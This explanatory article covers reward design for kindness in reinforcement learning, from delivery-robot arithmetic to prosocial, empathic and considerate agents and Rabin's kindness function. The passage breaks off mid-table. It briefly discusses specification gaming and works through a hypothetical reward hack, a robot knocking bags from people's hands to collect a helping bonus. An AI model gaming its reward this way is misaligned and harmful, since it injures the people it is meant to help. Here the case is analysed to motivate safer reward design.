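# Kindness as a reinforcement learning objective: how to specify it, and what feedback keeps it

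## Rewards, kindness and the example used throughout

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, and an action may affect the reward only many steps later. Engineers have used the method to teach programs to play board games, to make robots walk and, more recently, to shape how language models answer people. The reward usually measures how well the agent does a task. Kindness as a reinforcement learning objective is the proposal to make the reward also depend on how the agent treats others, in the hope that the trained agent will help people even when doing so doesn't advance the task.

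A reward is a single number, and designers have to use it to convey everything they want an agent to value in its dealings with people. Kindness, in the ordinary sense, includes much that is hard to measure, such as why someone helped, whether they meant to, and whether the other person was glad of it.

### How reinforcement learning works

At each step the agent is in some state, which is the description of its surroundings available to it. For a chess program this is the position on the board, and for a mobile robot it is the camera images and battery level. The agent takes an action, and the environment, which is everything outside the agent, moves to a new state. The reward function turns what has happened into a number, which is the agent's reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, $\pi$, where $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The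 policy can be a table with a row for each state in a toy problem, but in a modern system it is usually a neural network, and learning adjusts the network's parameters so that actions which led to more reward become more probable.

Taking the largest reward on offer at each step is often a bad plan, because an action also changes which states, and so which rewards, come next. A robot that stops to recharge earns nothing while it stands there, yet a robot that never recharges soon earns nothing at all. Learning algorithms therefore aim at the return, the sum of all later rewards with the distant ones scaled down:

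$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. A reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about 35% as much with $\gamma = 0.9$, and about 90% as much with $\gamma = 0.99$. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. If the task consists of episodes that end, as chess games do, $\gamma$ can be 1 and the return is a plain sum.

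The agent cannot know its return in advance, so many algorithms have it learn an estimate. The value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows its policy from there on, $v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$. A related function, $q_\pi(s,a)$, gives the expected return from taking action $a$ first and following the policy afterwards. One simple way to estimate either is to average the returns that followed on past occasions. The accuracy of these averages depends on the agent's experience, and an agent that has never helped anyone has no useful estimate of the return from helping. A learning agent therefore has to keep trying actions that currently look inferior.

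### The delivery robot

Suppose a robot delivers parcels along a city pavement and earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends delivering. Occasionally it meets a person who has dropped their shopping. The robot can drive on, or it can spend one step helping and then resume its delivery. Helping earns no task reward, but it is worth 3 to the person, on a scale where one step of delivery is worth 1.

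With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that drives on and keeps delivering has a return of 10. A robot that helps first gets 0 for that step and the same stream of rewards one step later, so its return is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Helping gives up exactly one step's reward for any $\gamma$ below 1, since $1/(1-\gamma) - \gamma/(1-\gamma) = 1$, so the best policy with the task reward alone is never to help. Early in training the robot may well help somebody by chance, while it is still trying things out, but its estimate for helping will settle at 9, against 10 for driving on, and learning will push the probability of helping towards zero.

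The 3 doesn't enter this calculation, so the robot would behave the same way if it were 300. Without discounting, over 1,000 steps with a person in difficulty at 50 of them, a robot that never helps earns 1,000 and one that always helps earns 950. When the robot never helps, the people on the pavement go without help worth 150 to them. Anyone who counts both sides would want the robot to stop and help. It doesn't because its reward function has no term for those people, not because it bears them any ill will.

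The example makes the designers' task easier by assuming that help always succeeds and that somebody already knows the benefit is worth 3. Neither assumption would hold on a real pavement.

### Reward, objective and what the agent pursues

People easily confuse three things when they talk about what a robot like this "wants". The first is the reward that trains it, here 1 per step of delivery. The second is the objective its designers have in mind, presumably something like delivering parcels promptly without being a nuisance, and perhaps helping passers-by. The third is what the trained robot actually pursues, which shows in how it acts across many situations, including ones it never met in training.

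The reward and the designers' objective come apart because the objective is mostly unwritten. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, point out that games come with a score, while tasks such as answering emails or running a business do not, and that users have only an implicit understanding of what they are after. They call the resulting difficulty the agent alignment problem: how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. Even the toy reward above shows it. A robot that earns 1 for every step spent delivering has no reason to take the short route, since the long one pays just as well. (Specification gaming, in which an agent scores high on the reward as written while defeating its purpose, is according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) very common.)

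The gap between the reward and what the agent pursues is less obvious. During training, the algorithm uses the reward to adjust the policy, but afterwards the policy goes on producing actions whether or not anyone computes a reward. Leike and colleagues argue that anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimizing for, which is true of the training algorithm but may be false of the trained agent. If the robot is rewarded for helping, it might come to pursue people's welfare, tidy pavements, or the reward itself. These goals all produce the same behaviour on a street where every spill belongs to somebody who wants it picked up, but they could lead to different behaviour on another street. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a goal that fitted the training leads to unwanted results in new situations. Leike and colleagues also distinguish a misaligned policy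 from a misaligned reward, and they offer their approach as a research direction without any guarantee of success.

### What counts as kindness

Kindness here means benefiting someone else for that person's sake, usually at some sacrifice to oneself. The definition follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* entry, which calls behaviour with that motive altruistic and lists "kind" among the words that convey the same idea.

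Acting for another's good does not always involve a loss. If a man is too ill to use his theatre ticket and rings the box office so that somebody else can have it, he acts purely for that person's good and loses nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an act altruistic in a strong sense if the person does it despite seeing that it involves some loss of their own well-being. In the weak sense, the other's good need only be part of the reason. The robot's help resembles the strong case because the robot gives up a reward of 1, although it may have no well-being to lose. The arithmetic does not depend on whether it does.

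Altruism also allows mixed motives. A driver who slows down near playing children, partly for their sake and partly to avoid prosecution, still acts altruistically. Likewise, an agent that earns a reward for helping can be kind if the other person's good is also among its reasons, but not if the reward is its only reason.

Other definitions give different weight to motive, intention and result. *Altruism* also records a broader use of the word, for any behaviour that benefits others regardless of motive, as when a mother bear risks her life for her cubs. *Developing kind emotions in caring environments*, a review of psychological research, calls that wider class prosociality, whose motives include empathy, conformity and the hope of recognition or reward, and reserves "kindness" for behaviour motivated by genuine concern. *Young Children's Conceptualisations of Kindness* notes that some authors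 require only that an action be "intended to benefit others". *Kindness*, a pilot study for a measurement scale in healthcare, agrees with those who judge kindness by the result as the recipient perceives it rather than by the intention.

These disagreements are easier to follow if we separate kindness into outcome, intention and motive. The outcome is what happens to the other person. The intention is the result the agent acts to bring about, and the motive is its reason for wanting that result. If the robot's wheel accidentally knocks a rolling tin back to its owner, the outcome is good but the robot did not intend it. If the robot crushes a box of eggs while trying to hand it back, the intention is good but the outcome is bad. A robot might also gather up the shopping carefully and put it back in the bag only because the shopping blocks its way. The outcome and intention are then good,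 but the motive is not kind, since the robot would have swept everything into the gutter if that had been quicker. Even a good motive can lead to the wrong act. The Stanford Encyclopedia allows that someone may be wrong about what benefits another person, and that we can admire her motive while judging that she should not have acted as she did.

Researchers sometimes train for compassion instead of kindness. Compassion is narrower because it responds specifically to suffering. *Mind full of kindness* reports that Strauss and colleagues reviewed the literature on compassion and identified five elements: recognising suffering, understanding that suffering is universal, feeling for the person who suffers, tolerating the uncomfortable feelings that result, and being motivated to act. Two of the five involve feelings, which makes the list an awkward target for a reward.

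### What a reward can observe

A reward function works from states and actions, or from the judgement of people who have seen them, so it captures the outcome best. A camera can show whether the shopping is back in the bag. It is harder to establish that the help was worth 3 to the owner, because no sensor measures benefit and designers must rely on signs such as a smile, a rating or an answer to a question. What a rating measures depends on how kindness is defined. If kindness is whatever the recipient perceives as kind, a rating measures it almost directly, but on the Stanford Encyclopedia's account a rating is only evidence, because people can be mistaken about what is good for them.

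Intentions show in behaviour, at least over many trials. A robot that returned one tin by accident will not return the next ten, so a reward that depends on all of them will mostly go to robots whose policies are directed at returning tins.

Motives are harder to reward than behaviour. *Fake kindness, caring and symbolic violence* splits kindness into a behavioural component, which is everything an onlooker can observe (how someone looks and listens, their tone of voice, language and posture), and a teleological one, which is its purpose. Two robots that take the same actions in every training situation earn the same reward, whatever their purposes, so training cannot favour the one that acts for the person's sake. Designers can rule out some of the wrong motives by varying the situations. For example, a robot that only wants a clear path will ignore shopping that has rolled off to the side,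 and so miss a reward for helping there. Designers cannot rule out every wrong motive this way, because training will always leave some situations out.

### The same scheme in language models

For a language model (a network that produces text), the state is the conversation so far, the action is the model's next output, and the policy is the probability it gives each possible output. A conversation doesn't come with a score, so the reward has to come from somewhere else.

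In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a model that can follow instructions. They collect people's preferences between answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and developers use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more probable.

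RLHF belongs to post-training, the last of several stages of training. Developers first pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples, which according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives it a broad base of information. They may then add mid-training, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as an intermediate phase, typically on more specialised data and shorter than pre-training. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, RLHF or a related method, and reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

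Lambert uses two replies to a person panicking about a presentation the next day to illustrate what preference training does. One tells them to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run and then rest. Most people would call the second reply kinder. Lambert presents the difference as one of style, which raters can see in the text. Their preference does not show whether the warmer reply also leaves the person better prepared or better rested.

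### Three questions

To make the indifferent robot kind, designers have to specify kindness. If they do this by adding the person's 3 to the reward, they have to decide whose benefit counts, what units to measure it in, and whether a clumsy attempt should earn any reward.

They also need the agent to learn it from the feedback available. People rarely drop their shopping, most of them can't give the robot a numerical reward, and a thank-you that reaches the company a week later is hard to connect with one step out of many thousands.

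The behaviour also may not last. The company may stop computing the extra reward once the robot is on the street, or may retrain the robot for a new city without including any spilled shopping. Similarly, a language model that learned compassion in mid-training may lose it in post-training.

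## Adding another person's welfare to the reward

The obvious way to cure the delivery robot's indifference is to add a term for the other person's welfare to its reward:

$$R = r_{\text{own}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{other}}$$

Here $r_{\text{own}}$ is the task reward, $r_{\text{other}}$ measures how well the other person fares, and the kindness weight $\lambda$ (lambda) sets how much $r_{\text{other}}$ counts. When somebody has dropped their shopping, helping now gives the robot a return of $3\lambda + 9$ and driving on gives it 10, so the robot stops to help whenever $\lambda$ is above one third.

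Some researchers write this other-regarding reward as a weighted average, $(1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{own}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{other}}$. Both forms favour the same policies, because multiplying every reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best. For example, $\alpha = 0.5$ corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. When there are several other people, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, multiply the average of the others' rewards by $\lambda$. In their model, an agent with $\lambda = 0$ is selfish, and one with a negative $\lambda$ gains when others lose.

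The equation specifies very little until the designer defines $r_{\text{other}}$. In a computer game, the programmer can use the other player's score. Elsewhere, the agent has to infer it from the other person's behaviour, copy it from its own reward, or use a substitute, such as what the other person will be able to do afterwards. With any of these methods, designers have to ask whose welfare to include, what happens when the other person wants something the agent didn't expect, and what happens to people whose welfare is left out.

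### When the agent can read the other's score

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, worked with the easiest case, where the learner sees the other's reward directly. In a stag hunt, two players simultaneously choose between hunting a stag and foraging for mushrooms. In one version, hunting together gives each player a reward of 2, and foraging gives 1 whatever the other player does. A player who hunts alone is gored by the stag and receives a low reward $g$. Joint hunting and joint foraging are both stable, since neither player gains by switching alone. Both players do better when they hunt together, but selfish learners often end up foraging.

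Suppose $g = -2$ and a player expects the partner to hunt with probability $p$. Hunting is worth $2p - 2(1-p)$ on average and foraging is worth 1, so a selfish player hunts only if $p$ is above 0.75. Players who start out less confident than that will forage, see each other forage, and become even less confident.

If one player has $\alpha = 0.5$, the partner's payoff counts as much as its own. When this player forages while the partner hunts, the partner's injury lowers the first player's utility to $(1-2)/2 = -0.5$, so foraging is no longer safe. Hunting now gives this player the higher expected utility whenever $p$ is above 0.375, half the earlier threshold, and a partner who keeps meeting a hunter learns to hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that, in general, the set of starting beliefs from which a pair ends up hunting grows as either player becomes more prosocial. If even one player's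 $\alpha$ is high enough, learning leads only to joint hunting.

In Peysakhovich and Lerer's simulations of pairs, one prosocial agent worked almost as well as two, though it did not guarantee the better outcome. With five players on a star-shaped network, making the central player prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted, but when every player was connected to every other, a single prosocial agent had little influence. They also tried a "weak-link" game, in which the success of a five-player project depends on whoever works least. Coordination stayed poor even when all five players were prosocial.

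The next experiments used games on a 5×5 grid, where agents learned from raw pixels. In Harvest, a young plant gives 1 point to whoever picks it, and a mature one gives 2 points to both players. Making one agent prosocial helped, because random play often stumbles on mature plants, and once one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too. It helped little in a grid version of the stag hunt. The stag runs towards the nearest agent, so early in training an agent usually meets it alone, gets hurt, and learns to keep away. Because this happens before the agent has seen a joint hunt succeed, the extra term in its reward cannot teach it the value of hunting together.

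Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend prosociality partly as a way to raise the agent's own long-run payoff, which is a different aim from kindness. It works in a stag hunt because both players rank the outcomes in the same order. They warn that where interests conflict, a partner may exploit the prosocial agent, and that if the partner cannot adapt, the agent does better by playing selfishly. Most of the robot's actions on a pavement have only a weak effect on others' payoffs, and Peysakhovich and Lerer note that in such cases rewards become noisier and learning may slow down.

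### Inferring what the other wants

In *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues, 2022), the learner can't see the other agent's reward, so it estimates it by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain the observed actions. The learner first fits a model of which action the other agent takes in each state and treats the model's outputs as a rough value function. It then uses the differences in value between successive states to infer a weight for each event on a short list, such as the other agent eating a pellet or a door opening. Finally, it rescales these weights to match the total size of its own reward weights.

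The learner trains on $\beta\, r_{\text{own}} + (1-\beta)\, \hat r_{\text{other}}$, where $\hat r_{\text{other}}$ is an estimate of the other agent's reward and $\beta$ is the degree of selfishness. Senadeera and colleagues let $\beta$ vary with the situation. It rises towards 1 if an action would leave the other agent much better off than the learner, and falls towards 0 if the action would leave the other agent much worse off. This is meant to stop the learner from sacrificing itself whenever the other agent would benefit, for instance by letting a predator eat it.

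Senadeera and colleagues tested this in Pacman, where the player eats pellets and avoids a ghost. After eating a power pellet, the player can also attack the ghost, which normally earns 50 points. The sympathetic Pacman harmed the ghost less often than a selfish one and won more games. They speculate that it won more because always avoiding the ghost is a simpler policy to learn. In the smallest maze, the average $\beta$ was 0.27 for actions that harmed the ghost and 0.86 for actions that got Pacman killed. Some fixed values of $\beta$ also gave good results, but a designer would have to find them first.

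In a second set of worlds, the learner could give up 1 point to open a door for an agent that could not open it. A selfish learner had no reason to do so. The sympathetic learner opened the door, but less often in the world where the other agent took longer to benefit.

The estimates were less reassuring, because in both door worlds the method inferred that the other agent disliked the learner eating the learner's own pellets, with weights of −1.7 and −3.3. The other agent had no obvious reason to dislike this, except perhaps that the game ended once the learner had finished. When Senadeera and colleagues made $\beta$ more sensitive in the second world, the learner won less often, which they attribute partly to the inferred dislike. A delivery robot with the same fault might neglect its parcels because it wrongly inferred that delivering them annoyed a passer-by.

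It is also harder to infer what people want when they are themselves kind. If a man carries his neighbour's bags every week, an observer who treats choices as preferences will conclude that he enjoys carrying bags, and a robot built to please him will give him more to carry. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that behaviour in a single group generally has several possible explanations, even when the observer already knows how altruistic each person is. Watching the same people in different groups rules some of these out, because a liking for carrying bags may explain how the man behaves with his neighbour but not how he behaves with a stranger. If each agent appears in two groups that differ enough, the observer can recover everyone's rewards up to an added constant. Villin and Dimitrakakis also found that an "altruistic" policy based on muddled estimates can be hostile.

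### Copying the agent's own reward

An agent can avoid all this inference by assuming that others want what it wants. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, build the assumption into a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns the value $q(s,a)$ of each action. Their agent learns an ordinary value function $Q$ from its own rewards. After each step it also constructs an imaginary state, $s^{\text{emp}}$, in which it and the other agent have changed places, and looks up how good that state would be for itself. It chooses its actions with a second network, trained towards the target

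$$y^{\text{emp}} = \beta\, y + (1-\beta)\,\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s^{\text{emp}}, a')$$

where $y$ is the usual estimate of its own return and $\beta$ is again its selfishness.

In one test, a robot shared a room with a randomly wandering cat. When they collided, the one above or to the right harmed the other. The robot earned 1 for every step it stayed operative, and a harmed cat left the room, so harming the cat removed the only danger. Selfish robots harmed it often. Less selfish ones learned more slowly and survived less well at first, but eventually stayed operative without hurting the cat. In another test, a robot and a human collected nine batteries, the first worth 1 to whoever took it and each further one worth 0.1 less. Their rewards were most equal at $\beta = 0.5$. At 0.25, the robot left itself with fewer batteries than the human. Each result is an average of only five runs, and the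 programmers hand-coded the swapping of places, including a view of the cat's surroundings when the robot couldn't see the cat.

Copying works for harms that almost any agent would suffer, but it fails where tastes or abilities differ. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that is rewarded for plugging itself into a wall socket, which would not benefit a cat. They suggest combining their method with inverse reinforcement learning, or letting the other agent signal when the empathy is mistaken.

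Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, proposes the same assumption for language models. He defines kindness as the intrinsic motivation to maximise the reward of a target individual. With $M$ for the model and $P$ for the person it is talking to, the objective is

$$\max_{a_t^M}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R^P(a_{t+1}^P \mid s_{t+1}^P)\right]$$

In words, the model should choose the message $a_t^M$ that leads to the highest expected reward for the person's next action. The model knows neither the person's reward function nor how the person will reply, so Hewson substitutes the model's own version of both. The model's reward has two parts: the ordinary score from RLHF and an intrinsic reward, IRF, whose content he leaves open. With a bar over anything in which the speakers' names have been swapped, and $\hat a_{t+1}$ for the model's guess at the person's reply, the objective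 becomes

$$\max_{a_t}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{RLHF}(\overline{\hat a_{t+1}} \mid \overline{s_{t+1}})\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\text{IRF}(\overline{a_t} \mid \overline{s_t})\right]$$

Hewson calls the training procedure "Naive Kindness". For each conversation in a set of prompts:

1. The model writes its reply.
2. The algorithm adds the reply to the conversation, which gives the situation the person now faces.
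3. The model writes the person's next message on their behalf.
4. The algorithm swaps the names, so that the person's message appears as the model's own.
5. The RLHF reward scores that message, the intrinsic reward scores the model's reply as seen from the other side, and the sum trains the model.

Hewson reports no experiment with this procedure, so the paper doesn't show whether a model trained this way would treat people any better. The reward may also be a poor target, because step 5 measures the person's welfare with a score meant for an assistant's answers. The model therefore gets the highest reward when it predicts that the person will reply like a good assistant. A grieving user who replies with two angry words would score badly however much the conversation had helped. Hewson says that assuming people want what the model wants "will be far from the truth", and that RLHF probably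 damages the model's ability to take another's perspective.

A companion paper, *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (Hewson, 2024), widens the objective to the discounted future rewards of every individual the model knows about. It also divides the network into modules, one of which learns only to predict text while another learns from reward. This separation should keep reward from distorting the model's picture of other people. The design still has no way to infer a reward function that differs from the model's own, and Hewson states that it "lacks experimental validation".

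### What others will be able to get or do

Another substitute for welfare is the state in which the agent leaves things. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, imagine students who share a kitchen. The learner cooks, finishes and leaves, and somebody else then comes in. At the learner's final step, in state $s'$, they add to its reward

$$\gamma\, \alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\, V(s')$$

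where each $V$ is a possible value function for a later user and $P(V)$ is the probability that it is the right one. The "caring coefficient" $\alpha_2$ does the work of $\lambda$.

Their kitchen experiments compare this with a method adapted from Krakovna and colleagues, in which a self-regarding learner considers only what it could do itself if it came back. After cooking with peanuts, the self-regarding learner took one extra step to clean up, but the next cook, who had an allergy, still couldn't use the kitchen. The considerate learner took two steps and disinfected it. In another scenario, the self-regarding learner was tall and might put the salt back on the top shelf, so the shorter person who came next needed an extra step. When both users had the same abilities, the two methods did equally well. Both learned to close the fridge so that the food did not spoil, and to turn on the oven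 for someone who would need it next, which saved that person two steps.

The experimenters gave the learner the next user's true value function in these tests, so the results show how much it helps to know what others need, but not how to find out. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong set of value functions could make the learner's behaviour harmful. They also found that a learner can sometimes get more reward by never finishing, because later users' expected returns enter its reward only when it finishes, and those returns may be negative. They prove that this does not happen if there is no discounting and every step gives the learner a negative reward.

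A designer who doesn't know what others value can still reward the learner for what others are able to do. In a second formula, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues replace expected return with the probability that a later user will be able to start their task. They tested it with a mail room, one key, and five agents who had access to different rooms. With $\alpha_2 = 1$, the learner left the key in the nearest room, where two of the five agents could reach it. With $\alpha_2 = 5$, it took the key to a room that four could enter, and with $\alpha_2 = 25$, to the common area, which all five could enter.

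Senadeera and colleagues describe work by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an altruistic agent learns to maximise another agent's future choices, for instance by opening a door so that the other can reach more states. The altruistic agent has no goal of its own and doesn't need to know the other's. This is an advantage when people want different things, because each person still makes their own choice. But the number of states a person can reach is not the same as their welfare. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues make this objection to empowerment, a related measure that can respond to features of the world people have no interest in controlling. An agent that maximises reachable states might also open a gate that a parent had closed to keep a toddler off the road.

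### Coupling the agent's state to its partner's

The approaches so far add the other's welfare as a separate term in the reward. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, start instead from the agent's own bodily needs. Each agent has to keep its energy level near a set point, and the drive $D$ measures how far the level is from that point. The reward is proportional to the fall in drive from one step to the next, $D_t - D_{t+1}$, so an agent gains reward by moving toward its set point and loses reward by moving away.

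In the simplest simulation, modelled on experiments with capuchin monkeys, a Possessor has food and a Partner has none. At each step an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low, and the Possessor can either eat or pass food across. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row. Yoshida and Man compared four Possessors over 20 runs each. One had access only to its own energy, and one could also observe the Partner's. A third could not observe the Partner's energy, but its drive included half of the Partner's:

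$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + 0.5\, D_{\text{partner}}$$

The fourth Possessor had both the observation and the coupling. Neither of the uncoupled Possessors learned to share, and their episodes stayed short. Both coupled Possessors shared food, and their episodes lasted longer. The one that couldn't see its Partner's state passed food constantly, while the one that could see it passed food more selectively, when the Partner was low.

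The failure of observation alone is unsurprising, because information about a need cannot change the behaviour of an agent that gains nothing from meeting it. Without the coupling, the Partner's hunger does not appear in the Possessor's reward, and Yoshida and Man show that eating is then always the best action. Since the reward is a difference in drives, the coupling adds half the Partner's drive and therefore half the Partner's reward, which is the basic formula with $\lambda = 0.5$. The simulation adds the finding that coupling supplies the incentive to help and observation improves the timing.

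Yoshida and Man then removed the direct access to the Partner's energy. Each agent now displayed an "expression", a list of five numbers that depended on its energy, and the Possessor learned to read expressions by practising on its own. They tested this in a small grid world where the Possessor had to fetch food and carry it to the Partner:

| Possessor | Average steps with both agents alive |
|---|---|
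| Observes the Partner, no coupling | 342 to 356 |
| Coupled, no separate observation | 2147 |
| Coupled and observing | 2625 to 2812 |

The ranges cover two ways of presenting the Partner's expression to the learner. Results varied a good deal between runs, with spreads of roughly 370 to 560 steps in the coupled conditions. Using oneself as a model for reading others also relies on the assumption behind Empathic DQN, that the other agent is like the learner. The approach works here because Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same link between energy and expression. The learner would presumably not have fed a Partner that looked content when hungry.

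### Whose welfare, and at whose expense

The systems differ most in how they deal with unexpected wants. Few of them give any weight to bystanders.

| System | Whose welfare counts | When the other wants something different | Third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peysakhovich and Lerer | The partner, or the group average | The agent sees the partner's actual reward | No weight |
| Senadeera and colleagues | One observed agent | The agent adjusts, as far as behaviour reveals the difference | No weight |
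| Bussmann and colleagues | The closest other agent | The agent gives what it would want itself | No weight |
| Hewson, Naive Kindness | The person in the conversation | The model assumes its own wants | No weight |
| Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues | Everyone the designer lists | The agent adjusts, if the listed value functions are right | No weight unless listed |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | One lead agent | The other chooses among more options | No weight |
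| Yoshida and Man | One partner | The agent assumes the same needs and expressions | None in the simulations |

The last column is a serious gap for a model that talks to one person at a time. Hewson points out that the target may ask the model to do something unkind to a third party who isn't there. If the reward counts only the target's welfare, the model gets a higher reward by agreeing. For example, if a customer wanted help writing a cruel message, the reward would favour a crueller one.

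When the reward includes several people, the designer has to decide before training how to combine their welfare. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues had a learner play with a doll and then leave it somewhere for five others who would come later. When the reward used the average of everybody's prospects, the best policy was to leave the doll near the majority. When it used the prospects of whoever was worst off, the best policy was to minimise the distance for the furthest agent. A third version penalised the learner for making anyone worse off than at the start and gave no credit for improvements. The learner then left the doll where it was, because any move would have inconvenienced one particular agent. All three are defensible ideas of consideration.

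Including an agent's welfare in the reward doesn't guarantee its protection either. In another of their experiments, agent 2 owned a garden on the shortest path to an exit and lost 20 points whenever somebody walked through it. A learner that gave agent 2's welfare a weight of 1 walked round the garden. With a weight of 10, the learner lost 50 points building a fence, which forced agent 3 to take the long way too, even though the learner gave agent 3's welfare the same weight as its own. Keeping agent 3 out saved the owner 20 points, which the weight of 10 turned into 200. Without that weight, the 20 points saved would have been less than the 50 lost.

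People may also report their rewards on different scales, so a person who reports every inconvenience as a disaster will dominate any sum of raw rewards. Senadeera and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the other person's inferred weights to the size of the learner's own, but this assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call comparing different agents' rewards a classic philosophical problem and do not claim to have solved it.

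### Paying for kind acts or for welfare

All these methods base the extra reward on some measure of how the other fares. A bonus $b$ each time the robot picks up somebody's dropped shopping would be much simpler, since a camera can detect this, but the robot could then get more reward by making people drop things.

Suppose it can knock a bag out of someone's hand as it drives past, without losing any delivery time. It can then alternate between a step of driving, which earns 1, and a step of helping, which earns $b$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $b = 3$, the benefit of the help to the owner, the return is

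$$\frac{1 + \gamma b}{1 - \gamma^2} = \frac{3.7}{0.19} \approx 19.5$$

against 10 for a robot that delivers parcels and leaves people alone. Lowering the bonus doesn't solve the problem. Alternating beats delivering whenever $b$ is above 1, and an honest robot needs $b$ above 1 before it will stop for a spill it didn't cause. Any bonus that is large enough to produce help is therefore large enough to produce spills. If knocking the bag takes up a whole step, the scheme pays only when $b$ exceeds $1 + 1/\gamma$, or about 2.1, so a bonus between 1 and 2.1 would be safe. The safety would last until the robot found a quicker way to cause a spill.

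Now suppose the robot's reward also includes $\lambda$ times the *change* in the person's welfare, with $\lambda = 1$. Knocking the bag down gives a reward of $-3$, and picking up the shopping one step later gives 3. After discounting, these add up to $-3 + 0.9 \times 3 = -0.3$, and the delivery is also delayed by a step. The robot's return for the episode is 8.8, compared with 10 for driving on. If the owner drops the bag by accident, the loss occurs whatever the robot does next, and helping brings a return of $3 + 9 = 12$. This reward therefore encourages the robot to relieve needs but discourages it from creating them.

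This protection depends on the reward subtracting as much for harm as it adds for relief. The reward in Yoshida and Man's simulations does this, because any rise in the Partner's drive lowers the Possessor's reward. In the simulations' grid world, drive is the square of the distance from the set point, and a meal restores 0.1 units of energy. Feeding a Partner who is 0.1 below the set point therefore reduces the drive by 0.01, while feeding one who is 0.5 below reduces it by 0.09. If a designer rewarded only these reductions and ignored the rises, the Possessor would get nine times as much reward per meal by letting the Partner go hungry first.

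It also matters when the measurement starts. If the robot's software begins tracking a person's welfare only once it detects a spill, it counts the relief from the clean-up but not the harm from the spill, so it again rewards the robot for each act of help. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues avoid this by considering only the final state the learner leaves behind. Causing a spill and then cleaning it up completely doesn't change that state, so the learner has only wasted steps.

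Even a method meant to recover someone's welfare can end up rewarding acts instead. When Senadeera and colleagues inferred the other agent's rewards in their first door world, the door opening received by far the largest weight, 10.8, while eating a pellet received only 1.2. In their second world, the door itself received −2.3 and the pellet 3.2, which is closer to the other agent's goal. The first set of weights did no harm because the door stayed open once the learner had opened it, and the reward for opening it came only once. If the learner could have closed the door and collected the reward for each new opening, those weights would have rewarded it for repeatedly opening and closing the door.

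A reward based on another person's welfare is harder to exploit, but the robot receives as much reward for helping by accident as for helping deliberately, and none for trying to help and failing.

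## Rewarding kind intentions as well as kind outcomes

People don't usually judge a helper by results alone. They give some credit for a failed attempt to help, but little for help that was accidental or unavoidable. If the delivery robot's software forced it to stop at every spill, the shopping would still end up back in the bag, but calling the robot kind would seem odd. A reward that separates these cases has to account for what the agent expected to happen and what else it could have done.

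Economists tried to quantify kindness long before anyone trained robots to be kind. In *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, Rabin (1993) wanted to explain why people make sacrifices to help those who are kind to them and to punish those who are not, which required a measure of how kind an action is.

### What else the agent could have done

Rabin's kindness function compares the payoff an agent gives someone with the payoffs it could have given them:

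$$f = \frac{\pi - \pi^e}{\pi^h - \pi^{\min}}, \qquad \pi^e = \frac{\pi^h + \pi^l}{2}$$

Here $\pi$ is the other person's payoff from the chosen action, and $\pi^h$ and $\pi^{\min}$ are the highest and lowest payoffs the agent could have given them. The "equitable payoff" $\pi^e$ is halfway between $\pi^h$ and $\pi^l$, the other person's lowest payoff among the Pareto-efficient options. An option is Pareto-efficient if no other option makes one of the two people better off without making the other worse off. When every option gives the other person the same payoff, Rabin sets the score to 0.

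If the robot helps, it earns 0 and the person gains 3. If it drives on, it earns 1 and the person gains nothing. Both options are efficient, so the equitable payoff is 1.5 and the range is 3. Helping scores $(3 - 1.5)/3 = 0.5$ and driving on scores $(0 - 1.5)/3 = -0.5$. If helping is the robot's only option, the range and the score are both zero. Rabin makes the same point with a prisoner's dilemma in which one player can only cooperate. The other player has no reason to be grateful and always defects. He cites two psychological studies in which people judged others by their motives, though less strictly than his model does.

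Two further cases show how much the score depends on the alternatives:

| Robot's options (robot's payoff, person's payoff) | Score for helping | Score for driving on |
|---|---|---|
| Help (0, 3) or drive on (1, 0) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Help (0, 3) only | 0 | – |
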